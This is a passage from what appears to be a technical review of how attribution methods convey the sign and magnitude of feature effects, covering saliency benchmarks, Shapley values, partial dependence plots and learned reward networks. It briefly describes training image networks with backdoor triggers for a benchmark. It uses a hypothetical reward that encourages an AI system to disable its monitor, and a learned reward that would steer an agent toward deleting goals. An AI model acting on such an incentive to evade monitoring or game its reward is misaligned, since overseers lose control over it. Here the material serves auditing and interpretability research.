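Erasing the pixels that plain gradients or integrated gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy less than erasing pixels at random. Erasing those ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad left the retrained networks almost unable to classify the images. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which uses the same noisy gradients but keeps their signs, did worst of all on Food101 and Birdsnap, where the retrained networks still reached 83.14% and 65.02% accuracy. Squaring the gradients before averaging them lowered the Food101 accuracy from 83% to 8%.

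The large gains came from combining squaring with averaging over noise. When Hooker and colleagues squared single gradients without averaging, which gives the same ranking as taking the absolute value, every method improved, but only to slightly better than random.

The two steps depend on each other because signed gradients cancel when averaged. Suppose that over four noisy copies of an image, the gradient at one pixel is +3, −3, +2 and −2, and at another it is always +0.5. SmoothGrad gives the first pixel 0 and the second 0.5, so it ranks the weaker pixel higher. SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 6.5 and 0.25. VarGrad gives them 6.5 and 0, since the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. VarGrad would also give 0 to a pixel whose gradient was always +3, but such pixels seem to be rare. Hooker and colleagues found that for many images the mean gradient is much smaller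 than the mean squared gradient, which makes SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scores nearly the same.

Hooker and colleagues concluded that a score's magnitude may indicate importance far better than its direction does, and that a negative signal may matter as much as a positive one.

### What retraining measures

The second half of that conclusion points to a problem with the comparison. If strongly negative pixels matter as much as strongly positive ones, ranking pixels from the highest signed value to the lowest puts half of the important pixels at the end, so removing the top 90% leaves them in place.

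Hooker and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and erasing the rest. They considered it a poor way to tell methods apart, but together the two experiments show how informative each end of a ranking is. On Birdsnap, networks given only the 10% of pixels with the highest gradients reached 57.51% accuracy, and those given only the lowest 10% reached 56.08%. For integrated gradients, the figures were 62.64% and 60.30%. A random 10% gave about 38%, so both ends of these signed rankings were far more informative than a random sample, and about equally so. For SmoothGrad-Squared, the top 10% gave 55.32% and the bottom 10% gave 12.40%, so only the top end was informative.

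Plain gradients had therefore found informative pixels, and the benchmark penalized them for ranking half of those pixels last. A researcher who wants to rank pixels by importance should sort them by magnitude, but can still show the sign beside each one.

Retraining also removes any role for direction. The earlier example had the rewards R = 1.5h − 2d and R = 1.5h + 2d, where h is helpfulness and d is disabling the monitor. Suppose a researcher erases one feature and fits a new model to predict the reward from the other. For both rewards, the best possible model has a mean squared error of 4 without d and 2.25 without h, so d is the feature to erase first. A ranking by absolute gradient puts d first for both rewards. A ranking by signed gradient puts d first for the second reward, where its weight is +2, but last for the first, where its weight is −2. The absolute gradient would therefore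 score perfectly on ROAR for both rewards and the signed gradient for only one, although only the signed gradient shows which reward encourages disabling the monitor.

Other researchers doubt that ROAR measures importance to the original network at all. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) argue that it measures how much information is left for a new network to learn from, which can differ from how much information the original network used. If a network recognises a bird by its beak alone, erasing the beak removes everything it uses, but a new network can learn to recognise the bird by its wings. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy, so they test several levels of removal.

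The pattern of erased pixels may also contain information about the class, which a retrained network can learn to use, as *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* points out. This could account for some of the high accuracies in the table, though it is hard to say how much. The effect may differ between a map of scattered pixels and one that covers a whole object. In Hooker and colleagues' examples, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image.

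### Tests with a known answer

Two later benchmarks avoid retraining for each ranking by building tasks in which the researchers know where the relevant pixels are.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple solids on a grey surface. A network answers questions about each scene, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Since the answer depends on one object, a good saliency map should highlight only that object. The main test used 39,761 such questions, and the network answered 98.2% of them correctly. Arras and colleagues computed two measures for each map. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that falls on the right object. If that object covers K pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on it.

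Rank accuracy and mass accuracy both require maps without negative values, so signed maps had to be converted first. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the scores for red, green and blue into one non-negative number, some of which set negative scores to zero first. They used whichever worked best for each method. For rank accuracy, the largest absolute value of the three colours worked best for every method that needed this conversion. For mass accuracy, most methods did best with the sum of the squared scores, but integrated gradients and Deconvnet, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation, did best when negative scores were set to zero before squaring.

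The best method overall also discarded negative evidence. It was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and, at each layer, divides it among the neurons according to their contributions. This version counts only positive contributions in the hidden layers, and it reached a mass accuracy of 0.85. A version that counts contributions of both signs in every layer performed very poorly.

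This is good evidence that unsigned scores find objects better, but it is little evidence about direction, because the test only checks whether a map highlights the correct region. If a network classifies a ball as metal, a bright reflection may support that answer and a dull patch may count against it. Both are on the ball, so a map that confused them would score just as well.

The results also conflict with ROAR on which methods are good. Integrated gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.71, well above VarGrad's 0.58 and the plain gradient's 0.49. One possible reason for the conflict is that the studies used different baselines. Hooker and colleagues used a black image, while Arras and colleagues got their best result with the average colour of the training images. In their tests, a black baseline reduced both accuracies of integrated gradients to 0.27. The scenes have a grey background, so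 black represents absence especially poorly there. Still, integrated gradients did worse than chance on ROAR and was among the best methods on this benchmark, so it is risky to draw general conclusions about signs from either.

For the second benchmark, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) planted the cause of the prediction themselves. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, they trained networks with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network choose a target class whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. To do this, they added the trigger to some training images and changed their labels to the target class. A good saliency map for an image with the trigger should then highlight the trigger.

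Yang and colleagues tested each map by replacing its highest-ranked pixels, as many as the trigger covers, with the same pixels from the clean image. They recorded how much of the trigger those pixels included and how often the network still chose the target class. They compared absolute with signed scores on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of traffic signs. All three gradient-based methods did better with absolute values on every data set. Taking absolute values made almost no difference for Grad-CAM, even after Yang and colleagues removed the step that sets negative totals to zero. Methods that integrate gradients from a baseline depended less on absolute values when the images were darker on average.

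A signed score does not do well here, even though the researchers know the direction, since they trained the network to raise the target class's score when the trigger appears. The likely reason is that dark pixels in the trigger, like those in the fur of a black dog, can have negative gradients although they support the prediction. Taking the absolute value ranks them highly again. Integrated gradients multiply by the difference from the baseline, so their sign is closer to that of the pixel's contribution, which may be why taking absolute values helps them less consistently. Yang and colleagues then used absolute values for the gradient-based methods and signed values for the integration-based ones.

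An auditor looking for a backdoor could reasonably use absolute gradients to find its trigger. The benchmark does not test whether the auditor can then work out what the trigger does, because its designers supplied that information.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* compared ways of handling negative scores on a simpler problem, in which networks learned logical rules built from AND, OR and exclusive-OR gates. Each input also contained values that did not affect the answer. The researchers counted how often a method scored a value needed for the answer below an irrelevant one. They tested each of 14 methods with negative scores left unchanged, set to zero, and replaced by their absolute values.

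| Best treatment of negative scores | Methods |
|---|---|
| Absolute value | 3, including integrated gradients |
| Set to zero | 4, including a Shapley-value method |
| Leave as they are | 7, including attention weights and Grad-CAM |

Leaving the scores unchanged worked best for half of the methods, but this is weaker support for keeping signs than it seems, because the three treatments are identical for attention weights, which cannot be negative, and for Grad-CAM, which normally sets negative totals to zero itself. The table is better evidence that no single rule suits every method. The measure also tests only whether an input was needed. When an AND gate is false because one of its inputs is false, that input decided the answer, and the measure gives full credit to any method that scores it highly, whatever the sign.

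### Evidence that negative scores carry meaning

Brocki and Chung trained one network to handle missing pixels and used it for every deletion test, so they did not have to train a new network for each ranking. In about half of the training batches, they set random pixels and small squares of pixels to zero. This lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101 and from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet.

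Brocki and Chung then erased pixels in two orders, highest score first and lowest score first, and plotted the network's score for the predicted class each time. With a good ranking, the class score should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they used the area between the two curves as their measure. The table gives this area for Food101. A larger area is better, and a random ranking gets zero.

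| Method | Ordinary training, signed | Ordinary training, absolute | Training with erased pixels, signed | Training with erased pixels, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 22.6 | 67.7 | 29.4 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 15.5 | 66.0 | 24.8 |
| SmoothGrad × input | 30.3 | 23.7 | 69.4 | 27.0 |

Absolute values did better for two of the three methods with ordinary training, but with the new training signed values did better for all three, by more than a factor of two. SmoothGrad-Squared, which did especially well on ROAR, only went from 31.2 to 31.3. Signed integrated gradients also did better than the absolute version on ImageNet (61.8 to 29.2) and CIFAR-10 (59.6 to 34.9).

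The measure favours signed scores, much as ROAR favours unsigned ones. The lowest signed scores belong to pixels that count against the predicted class, and erasing those first can raise the class score and widen the gap between the curves. The lowest absolute scores belong to pixels that hardly matter, so erasing those first can at most keep the class score level for a while. Even a perfect unsigned ranking would score worse than a signed one if the image contained much evidence against the class.

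The shape of the curves is more convincing than the size of the area. In the networks trained with erased pixels, the class score rose while Brocki and Chung erased pixels with negative scores, and began to fall once none were left. Erasing random pixels produced no such rise. If the negative signs had been noise, the class score should not have risen. In the ordinary networks it fell immediately, and Brocki and Chung suggest that damage from the holes left by erased pixels outweighed the benefit of removing contrary evidence.

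They also conclude that signed maps may look speckled, with positive and negative pixels alternating over short distances, because the network really does use neighbouring pixels as evidence for and against its answer. Ancona and colleagues, among others, had attributed the speckling to the methods' failure to predict the sign. In a correctly classified photograph of beef tartare, about 2% of the pixels had strongly negative scores and another 2% strongly positive ones, and most of both groups lay on the food. Erasing the negative group raised the class score, and erasing the positive group lowered it. If the network does use neighbouring pixels in this way, that would also explain why both ends of a signed ranking were so informative in ROAR.

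Training with erased pixels produces a different network, and it may have made the network's response to erasure easier to predict instead of only removing a source of error. The experiment does not separate these possibilities. This matters because auditors usually have to examine a network as it is, and the table's results for ordinary networks are mixed.

Myana and colleagues found that their signed version was worse than the unsigned one at identifying the pixels that drive the prediction, and their results look much like those for ordinary training. In one test, they removed pixels in order of their scores and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence, so a lower area is better. On ResNet-101, the area was 0.33 for the unsigned version and 0.70 for the signed one. In another test, they revealed pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better. On ViT-Base, an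 image transformer, the area was 0.69 for the unsigned version and 0.41 for the signed one. Although the signed version had an advantage at finding objects, its pixel accuracy on ViT-Base was lower, at 0.51 compared with 0.71.

Myana and colleagues used standard pretrained networks, so they could not see whether the ranking would reverse in networks trained to cope with missing pixels, as it did for Brocki and Chung.

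### Shares of variance

Some methods never produce a sign in the first place. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, use Sobol indices, which engineers and physicists have long used to find out which inputs of a complicated model matter. The method needs only the network's outputs. It covers the regions of an image with masks of random strength, for instance by fading each region towards black, and runs the network on many such copies. The index of a region is the share of the variation in the output that the region accounts for. There are two versions:

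- The first-order index counts only the effect of the region on its own. It is Var(E[f | Xᵢ]) / Var(f), where Xᵢ is the state of region i and f is the output.
- The total index also counts every interaction between that region and others. It is the average variance that would remain if all the other regions were fixed, divided by Var(f).

Both indices lie between 0 and 1. For the two rewards above, the total variance is 2.25 + 4 = 6.25, so the index is 0.36 for helpfulness and 0.64 for disabling the monitor. These values are the same whether the reward rises or falls when the system disables the monitor.

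The total index detects effects that cancel in signed averages, as in the earlier example of f = x₁·x₂, where each input is +1 or −1. Knowing x₁ alone leaves the expected output at zero, so its first-order index is 0. But once x₂ is fixed, x₁ completely determines the output, so its total index is 1. Fel and colleagues point out that a large gap between the two indices means the effect of one region depends on others. An auditor could take such a gap as a warning that the feature may not have a single direction.

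The index gives the size of a region's effect, and a user can find the sign of that effect with one more measurement per region. Hiding the region and comparing the network's output with the original shows whether the region raised or lowered the score. The sign applies only to the image tested and to that way of hiding the region.

### Gradient norms for text

A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long vector, so the gradient at a word is also a vector, and the researcher has to reduce it to one number. Two common ways are to take its length, called the gradient norm, or to multiply it by the word's own vector, entry by entry, and add up the products. Only the second method, called gradient times input, can give a negative number and so show direction as well as magnitude.

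To see the difference, suppose a small classifier of film reviews adds up the vectors of all the words in a review and computes the score for "positive" as 3 times the first entry of the sum minus the second. The gradient of this score with respect to each word's vector is then (3, −1), which has length √10, or about 3.16.

| Word | Vector | Gradient norm | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | (2, 1) | 3.16 | +5 |
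| awful | (−2, −1) | 3.16 | −5 |
| the | (1, 3) | 3.16 | 0 |

Gradient times input gives the exact contribution of each word compared with a vector of zeros. The gradient norm gives all three words the same score, including the one that contributes nothing, because it measures how strongly the output would react to a change in the vector at that position, not how much the word there contributes. In a deep network the gradient varies from word to word, so the norm can show where the model is sensitive, but it still cannot distinguish praise from criticism.

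Text benchmarks can introduce the same bias as image benchmarks. If researchers plant a telltale word in a review and check only whether a method ranks it first, a signed method fails whenever the word counts against the class in question, unless they sort by absolute value. Deleting the word avoids the problem, because the change in the output shows both how much the word mattered and in which direction. Fel and colleagues describe deletion as the usual way to test single words in a language model.

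## Feature importance in tabular models

Many models in banking, medicine and criminal justice work on tables, in which each row is a case, such as a borrower, and each column is a feature, such as income or debt. A table has far fewer columns than an image has pixels, so analysts often give each column a single importance score for the whole model. Common scores are permutation importance, impurity importance and the mean absolute Shapley value, none of which shows whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the model's prediction.

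### Permutation and impurity importance

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one column of the test data. Analysts usually repeat the shuffle several times and average the results. If a model predicts loan defaults with 84% accuracy and shuffling the debt column lowers this to 76%, debt has an importance of 0.08. The model relies on debt, but higher debt could either raise or lower the predicted risk.

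A negative score means that shuffling the feature made the predictions more accurate, not that the feature lowers the output. This can happen by chance. Suppose the model makes almost no use of the borrower's house number. Shuffling that column changes eight of 1,000 predictions, and by luck five become right and three become wrong. Accuracy rises by 0.2 percentage points, so the importance is −0.002, and the next shuffle might give +0.002. If a negative score stays large on new data, the model is using the feature in a way that makes its predictions worse, like the reward model with a reversed sign that was compared with trusted ratings. Even then, the score would be negative whether the model wrongly raised its output or wrongly lowered it.

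Impurity importance, or Gini importance, applies to decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and to forests of such trees. The Gini impurity of a group is 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of class k. It is 0 if the group contains only one class and 0.5 if it is split evenly between two. Each question splits a group in two and reduces impurity by the group's impurity minus the average impurity of the two parts, weighted by their size. A feature's importance is the sum of these reductions over every question that uses it, with each reduction weighted by the share of training cases that reach the question. In a forest, this sum is averaged over the trees.

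Suppose 50 of 100 borrowers defaulted, and a tree splits all 100 into two groups of 50 by whether their debt is high. The table shows two opposite possibilities.

| Defaults with high debt | Defaults with low debt | Impurity before | Impurity after | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The tree contains the direction, since one branch leads to "default" and the other to "repaid", but the importance score omits it. The score also cannot be negative, because splitting a group never increases the weighted average impurity. Chance therefore affects this score differently from permutation importance. A tree picks whichever questions happen to fit its training data, so even a column of random numbers can build up a positive score.

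*Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management* (2021) compares mean absolute Shapley values with importance based on information gain, which uses entropy instead of Gini impurity to measure how mixed a group is. The "recoveries" column was the only significant feature by information gain, while the Shapley scores were spread over five features. The comparison was uneven because one score used the whole training set and the other used a sample of 2,000 test cases. Neither ranking shows whether a high figure in the "recoveries" column raised or lowered the predicted risk.

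### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. It imagines the players joining one at a time, records how much the payout changes when each one joins, and averages over every possible order. For a model, the features are the players and the output is the payout. SHAP, a popular family of methods, computes or approximates the result:

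φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out feature i, and n is the number of features. In the usual version, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the case being explained and the others take values from the data. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

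Suppose a model predicts a borrower's risk of default from two yes-or-no features, and the four combinations are equally common. The average prediction is 25%.

| Predicted risk | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 10% | 20% |
| Missed payment | 20% | 50% |

For example, an employed borrower with a missed payment has a predicted risk of 20%, compared with an average of 25%. If the missed payment is added first, it raises the average prediction from 25% to 35%, the mean of 20% and 50%. If employment is added first, it lowers the average prediction to 15%, and the missed payment then raises it to 20%. The missed payment adds 10 points in one order and 5 in the other, so its Shapley value is their mean, +7.5. Employment subtracts 10 points if it is added first and 15 if it is added second, so its value is −12.5. The two values add up to −5, the difference between this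 prediction and the average.

Across the four kinds of borrower, the Shapley values for missed payments are +12.5, +7.5, −7.5 and −12.5. They average to zero, so analysts usually drop the signs and report the mean absolute value, which here is 10. An analyst can recover the direction by plotting the signed values against the feature. The values are positive for borrowers who missed a payment and negative for those who did not, so missing a payment raises the predicted risk.

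A single Shapley value shows only whether a feature's value pushed one prediction up or down relative to the average, not whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the prediction. In a linear model where the feature has weight β, its Shapley value is β(x − x̄), where x is the feature's value and x̄ is its average. If each extra $1,000 of debt adds 3 points of risk and the average debt is $4,000, a borrower who owes $2,000 gets a Shapley value of −6 for debt. A reader could take this to mean that debt lowers the risk, when in this model debt raises it.

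Curved relationships can produce any combination of signs. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is x², where x is how far their blood pressure is above or below normal, and the average risk is 1.

| x | Output | Shapley value | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | +3 | raises the output |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | raises the output |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | lowers the output |
| −2 | 4 | +3 | lowers the output |

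Users often treat the sign of an attribution as the missing direction. *Multi-objective optimization and explanation for stroke risk assessment in Shanxi province* (2021) criticises traditional importance scores for ranking features without showing whether they raise or lower predictions, then describes a positive SHAP value as a positive effect of the feature. That is correct for one patient compared with the average, but a doctor could easily mistake it for advice about which way to change the feature.

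A feature can even have a positive Shapley value when changing it would not affect the prediction. Suppose a bank approves a loan (1) only if the applicant's income is sufficient and the paperwork is complete, and refuses it (0) otherwise. If each condition holds for half of the applicants, independently, the average output is 0.25. For an applicant who is refused with complete paperwork but too little income, the Shapley value is −0.375 for income and +0.125 for paperwork, although the bank would have refused this applicant with or without the paperwork. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses cases like this to argue that Shapley values mislead, because a feature that is never needed to keep or change a prediction can still appear to push it one way. The Shapley value correctly measures something else, since complete paperwork does improve the chances of an applicant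 whose income is unknown.

### Choices that reverse the sign

The sign also depends on how the analyst fills in values for the features not yet added. The analyst can draw these values from the whole data set or only from cases that resemble this one in the features already fixed. The two methods agree when features are independent but can give opposite signs when they are correlated.

Suppose f = a − 0.5b, where a and b are normally distributed with mean zero, variance one and correlation 0.9, and consider a case with a = b = 1. If absent features are averaged over their unconditional distribution, b gets a Shapley value of −0.5, which matches its weight. If they are averaged over their distribution conditional on the known features, fixing b at 1 also raises the expected value of a to 0.9. The expected output then rises from 0 to 0.4 if b joins first, and falls from 0.55 to 0.5 if b joins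 second. These changes average +0.175, so b gets a positive Shapley value despite its negative weight. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for the unconditional distribution on causal grounds, because the question is what the model does when someone sets the feature, not what the feature reveals about the others. Parts of the SHAP software already approximate this approach, and the paper considers it a mistake to "improve" them by switching to the conditional distribution.

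Shapley values also depend on the scale of the output, as *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows for models that produce a score, a probability and a final decision. Suppose a one-feature model gives three equally large groups of borrowers log-odds of default of −6, −2 and 0. The average is −2.67, so the middle group's Shapley value is +0.67. As probabilities, the same predictions are about 0.2%, 12% and 50%, with an average of 21%, so the middle group's Shapley value becomes negative, at −9 percentage points.

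Correlation between features can also make a feature's direction differ between models that fit the data equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable when developers retrain it, and complete. The proof concerns ranks, but signs have a similar problem. If two columns a and b are identical in the training data, the models a + b and 3a − b make the same predictions on every training row, although the coefficient of b is positive in the first and negative in the second. Their predictions differ only when a and b differ, which might not happen until after the model is in use.

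One way to avoid false confidence is to report magnitude and direction separately. *φ-Table* (2025) proposes a table listing each feature's SHAP importance beside a coefficient for its overall direction, along with the coefficient's interval and its stability under resampling. If a feature has high importance but its interval includes zero, the feature matters but has no single, simple direction, like blood pressure in the example above.

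### The impossibility theorems

Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. They are also linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input.

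A feature's SHAP score does not show whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, even in a model with only one feature. By completeness, the score in such a model is the output at the input minus the average output. Suppose the feature ranges evenly from 0 to 10 and the input is 5. Model A's output rises steadily from −1 to +1 as the feature goes from 4 to 6, and is flat on either side. Model B's output falls from +1 to −1 over the same range and is also flat elsewhere. Both models have an output of 0 at the input and an average of 0. If we subtract 10 from both outputs wherever the feature is below 2, both averages drop to −2 and both scores become +2, although A's output is rising at the input and B's is falling. Changing the outputs there by a different amount could produce any other score.

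Linearity extends the problem to bigger models, because adding a one-feature piece like this to a model adds its score to the existing ones. The main requirement is that the model class allows changes far from the input that leave the model the same nearby. Piecewise linear models, including ReLU networks, allow this, as *VARSHAP* (2025) notes. Linear models cannot change only far from the input, because their slope is the same everywhere. The reference data must also extend beyond the neighbourhood of the input, or the distant changes would not affect the score.

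Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls around the input. If the test recognises every rising model at least 80% of the time, it also labels some falling models as rising at least 80% of the time. Someone who ignored the score and answered "rising" at random 80% of the time would do as well.

The theorems show that the score can fail in the worst case, but they do not establish how often it fails, and it may be more reliable on real models. However, Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks easily meet the theorems' requirement of a rich model class, so an auditor cannot rule out the failure just because the model is an ordinary network.

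Despite these theorems, an analyst can recover direction in some cases. If the model is known to be linear, dividing a feature's Shapley value by the distance between the feature's value and its average gives the weight. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorems do not cover them, and a gradient gives the correct direction for a very small change. *VARSHAP* proposes a more local score, based on the variance of the predictions, to solve the problem. But the predictions of a model and its negative have the same variance, so such a score cannot show direction.

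Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether another $1,000 of debt would raise a borrower's predicted risk, an analyst can add $1,000 to the borrower's debt entry and run the model again. In the example above, comparing the outputs at 5 and 5.5 is enough to tell model A from model B.

Checking a general claim takes more queries. Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that a penalty applies throughout some neighbourhood of an input, but the penalty becomes a reward in 5% of that neighbourhood. Checking 90 random points would reveal this with 99% probability, since 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.01. If the exception covered only 0.1% of the neighbourhood, the auditor would need about 4,600 points for the same probability. The auditor also has to know which feature to vary, and attribution scores can still help with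 that.

### How often methods disagree about the sign

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, and 19 considered a difference in sign among the top features a disagreement. One described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

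The researchers measured this with sign agreement. They take the k features with the largest absolute scores from each method, count those that appear on both lists with the same sign, and divide by k. A low value can therefore mean that signs conflict or just that the lists contain different features. For example, if two top-five lists share four features, one with opposite signs, sign agreement is 0.6, even though the methods agree on the sign of three of the four shared features.

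One study compared six methods on two tables of personal data, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, use only the model's outputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one case, and KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values. On the photographs, the two methods shared 95% of their top features, or 92% counting only features given the same sign. They therefore gave the same sign to about 97% of the features they shared, and most of the shortfall in sign agreement came from features on only one method's list.

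Agreement was much lower on the other data. On the news articles, most pairs of methods matched on both rank and sign for fewer than 10% of the top features, though this is a strict test. On COMPAS, a seven-feature table about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs consistently agreed less.

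That pattern suggests that much of the disagreement comes from comparing methods that measure different quantities. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, which in a linear model have opposite signs whenever a feature's value is below the baseline. If half of the defendants are below the baseline, the two kinds of method will give that feature opposite signs for half of them, even if every score is correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons between gradients and KernelSHAP, and advises users to check first that both methods explain the same output and treat absent features in the same way.

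Practitioners do not seem to resolve disagreements between explanations this way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third which explanation better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky for an auditor, who probably expects a safety violation to lower the reward and would tend to reject an explanation that correctly showed the opposite.

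Later studies have mostly compared rankings instead of signs. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports rank correlations of at most 0.11 between SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trained networks to make two gradient-based explanations agree. On California house prices, this also raised how often LIME and SmoothGrad agreed on which of two features ranks higher, from 56% to 79%. But the training made the networks somewhat less accurate, and because it changes the network, it would not help an auditor who has to explain an existing model.

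### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

An analyst can plot a curve of how the model's output changes with a feature, instead of giving the feature a single score. For a partial dependence plot, the analyst sets the feature to the same value in every row, leaves the other columns unchanged, and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for a range of values. For the two rewards described earlier, the curve for disabling the monitor would be a straight line with a slope of −2 for one and +2 for the other.

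Like other signed averages, a partial dependence curve can hide opposite effects. In the earlier example of f = x₁·x₂, the curve for x₁ is flat. Individual conditional expectation plots draw a separate line for each row, so here they would show some lines rising and others falling.

Correlated features cause a worse problem, because setting a column to one value throughout creates rows that could not occur. *Look Who's Talking* (2021), which studies credit default among small Italian companies, warns that such artificial points can make a feature's effect misleading. They can even reverse its direction. Suppose a table contains each borrower's debt as recorded by the bank, a, and by a credit agency, b. The two always match and range evenly from 0 to 10. A model returns a when the figures are within 1 of each other and −a otherwise. The second case never occurs in the real data, so the output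 there always rises with debt. But when an analyst sets a to 5 in every row, only 20% of the rows have figures within 1 of each other, so the average output is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3. At a = 6 it is −3.6, so the curve slopes down.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid most of these impossible rows. The method divides the feature's range into bins and adds up the local effects from one bin to the next (*Technical Report*, 2019). Within each bin, the analyst uses only the rows that already belong there, moves the feature from the bin's lower edge to its upper edge, and averages the change in the output. With bins narrower than 1, the two debt figures stay close together and the curve correctly goes up.

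An ALE curve combines effects measured on different rows, so it may not describe any single row. Suppose again that f = x₁·x₂, but both features vary continuously and are almost equal in the data. The slope of the ALE curve for x₁ at each point is the average x₂ of nearby rows, which is about x₁, so the curve is a parabola with the same height at −1 and +1. For a row where both features are 1, moving x₁ to −1 changes the output from 1 to −1, but an analyst reading the curve might conclude that the move makes no difference. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also notes that the reliability of ALE results is hard to verify on small data sets. Narrow bins then contain few rows, so a handful of unusual cases can determine whether that part of the curve rises or falls.

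## Learned rewards and values in gridworlds and games

The direction of a feature's effect is harder to interpret in a learned reward than in a credit model, because the reward guides a whole sequence of actions rather than making one prediction per borrower. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and moves to the next state, and a reward function assigns a number to that transition. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Designers can write the reward function by hand for a simple game, but for harder tasks they train a network to predict the reward from human demonstrations or judgements.

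Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, argue for examining the reward network directly. If an agent trained on a learned reward behaves badly, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed, and watching the agent may not show which. They also expect rewards to stay simpler than policies as agents become more capable, much as the goal of getting to the airport is simpler than the list of turns to get there.

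### A reward network that penalized visible goals

Michaud and colleagues' first test was a small game on an 11-by-11 grid. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from two greyscale images, taken before and after each move. The training examples came from an expert agent and were labelled with the true rewards, so the data were much cleaner than human feedback would be.

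The true rule depends on both images because the agent hides the goal when it arrives. The first image shows where the goal is, and the second shows whether the agent is there. But when Michaud and colleagues mapped the magnitude of the gradient for each pixel, it was far larger in the second image than in the first. The network therefore seemed to be using some other rule, though the map did not show which. The researchers also tried integrated gradients, Shapley values and other methods, which performed poorly in this setting.

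They guessed that the network output 0 if it detected a goal in the second image and 1 otherwise. This rule fits the training data perfectly, because in that data a goal disappears only when the agent covers it. To test the guess, they made images that could not occur in the game.

| Second image | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Agent on one goal, another goal visible | 1 | close to 0 |
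| Agent on one goal, many others visible | 1 | a large negative number |

The first two results fit the guess, but the third does not. A network that only checked for a goal would output 0 no matter how many goals were in view. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to penalize visible goals. Its output was roughly 1 minus a penalty that grew with the number of goals in view.

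A signed gradient might have suggested the penalty earlier, but only to a reader who knew whether goals are brighter or darker than the floor.

In this game, the penalty for visible goals drives agents towards goals, because the only way to remove a goal from view is to stand on it. An auditor who knew the correct sign could still have thought that the penalty would drive agents away from goals.

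Michaud and colleagues then put goals in both corners. The network's output was now about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, compared with true rewards of 1 and 0. Yet in both versions of the game, agents trained on the learned reward collected almost as much true reward as agents trained on the true one. Reaching a goal still earned the highest learned reward. If all episodes have the same length, subtracting a constant from the reward at every step lowers the total equally for every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

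The penalty would matter if the agent had another way to make goals disappear. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that deletes every goal block when the agent reaches it. With two goals, standing on one earns about 0, because the other is still visible, while deleting both should earn about 1. The learned reward would therefore lead the agent to the deleting object, where it would earn nothing under the true reward. They did not build this version of the game, but the network had already rewarded a test image without any goals.

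### Different rewards with the same optimal policy

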